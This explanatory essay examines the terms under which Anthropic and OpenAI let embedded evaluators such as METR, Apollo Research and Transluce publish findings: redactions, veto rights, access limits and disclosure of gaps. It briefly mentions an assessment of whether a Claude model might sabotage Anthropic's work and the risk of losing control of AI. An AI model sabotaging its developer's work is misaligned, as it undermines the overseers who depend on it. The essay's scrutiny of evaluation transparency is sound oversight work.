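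On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given a team of six evaluators from METR access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that the company can't veto their conclusions. Anthropic can, however, require narrow redactions.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opened with a statement that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic told METR it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk and say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some of the redacted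 material was hard to describe without revealing it.

White summarised the main findings for the MPs, so the public has those but much less of the evidence behind them. Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that the use of AI in research accounted for most of the speed-up. Anthropic broadly agreed.

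Anthropic's defenders can point out that the terms did not protect it from criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already. A company with a veto might have wanted to block that second judgment.

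But a conclusion alone is of little use to people who want to check it. Ajeya Cotra had argued in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), that the science of losing control of AI is too young for anyone to rely on an auditor's verdict. There are no settled methods for measuring the danger, and researchers can't develop standards from judgments if they never see what those judgments are based on. METR's report partly supports her, since METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other researchers might have chosen a different one.

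The MPs had asked Anthropic on 27 November to explain the redactions. White refused to give them the unredacted report or the missing information, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR’s work". Members of Parliament don't build AI models, so they could hardly have used the information to compete. White didn't say whether Anthropic had considered letting them read it in confidence. Yet Anthropic published its models' pretraining loss on the day of the letter. Evidently the company will disclose some commercially sensitive information when it sees a strong enough reason, but it hasn't explained why it published the pretraining loss and withheld the redacted information.

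An evaluator can at least judge whether redactions are reasonable. METR (2026) did this in March, after reading the full version of Anthropic's report on whether the model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. It assessed the redactions by four criteria, including their scope and whether it agreed with Anthropic's stated reasons. This is the closest example in the labs' record to the independent review that Navaie wanted for withheld safety research.

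OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, names four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay, though the details vary.

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence but can't object merely because a finding is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something by talking to staff, it can publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can tell readers so.
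- Transluce has a six-week pilot and takes no payment for it. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models. Its main readers are OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns.

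The ban on discussing internal models is the most important of these limits, because outsiders can test only the models a company releases. Transluce will have access to at least one internal model, but its public report will omit what it finds about that model. The board committee is a partial remedy because its members can act on the full version, but they can't tell the public whether other experts would agree with it.

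The right to explain the gaps is a real protection. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls it "meta-transparency" and describes it as essential to the arrangement. Readers can trust a conclusion less if they know that a lab removed half the evidence, but they wouldn't know to do so if the report just looked short. Labs have sometimes cut very little. After METR's earlier evaluation of GPT-5, Sato of METR listed three kinds of material that METR had redacted, such as longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and said that none of the cuts had affected its conclusions or tone.

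Critics think OpenAI has promised more than it has delivered. Altman offered evaluators "employee-like access", but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of them could read the company's internal messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators. Access affects publication as much as redaction does, because evaluators can't report something they never learned about, or even list it as missing.

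Google DeepMind does not appear to have published comparable terms. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* had already urged the lab to invest more in outside tests for dangerous capabilities and to be more open about them. Without published terms, readers of an outside evaluation of Gemini can't tell whether Google had the right to remove an unflattering result, or whether the evaluators would have been allowed to disclose the removal.
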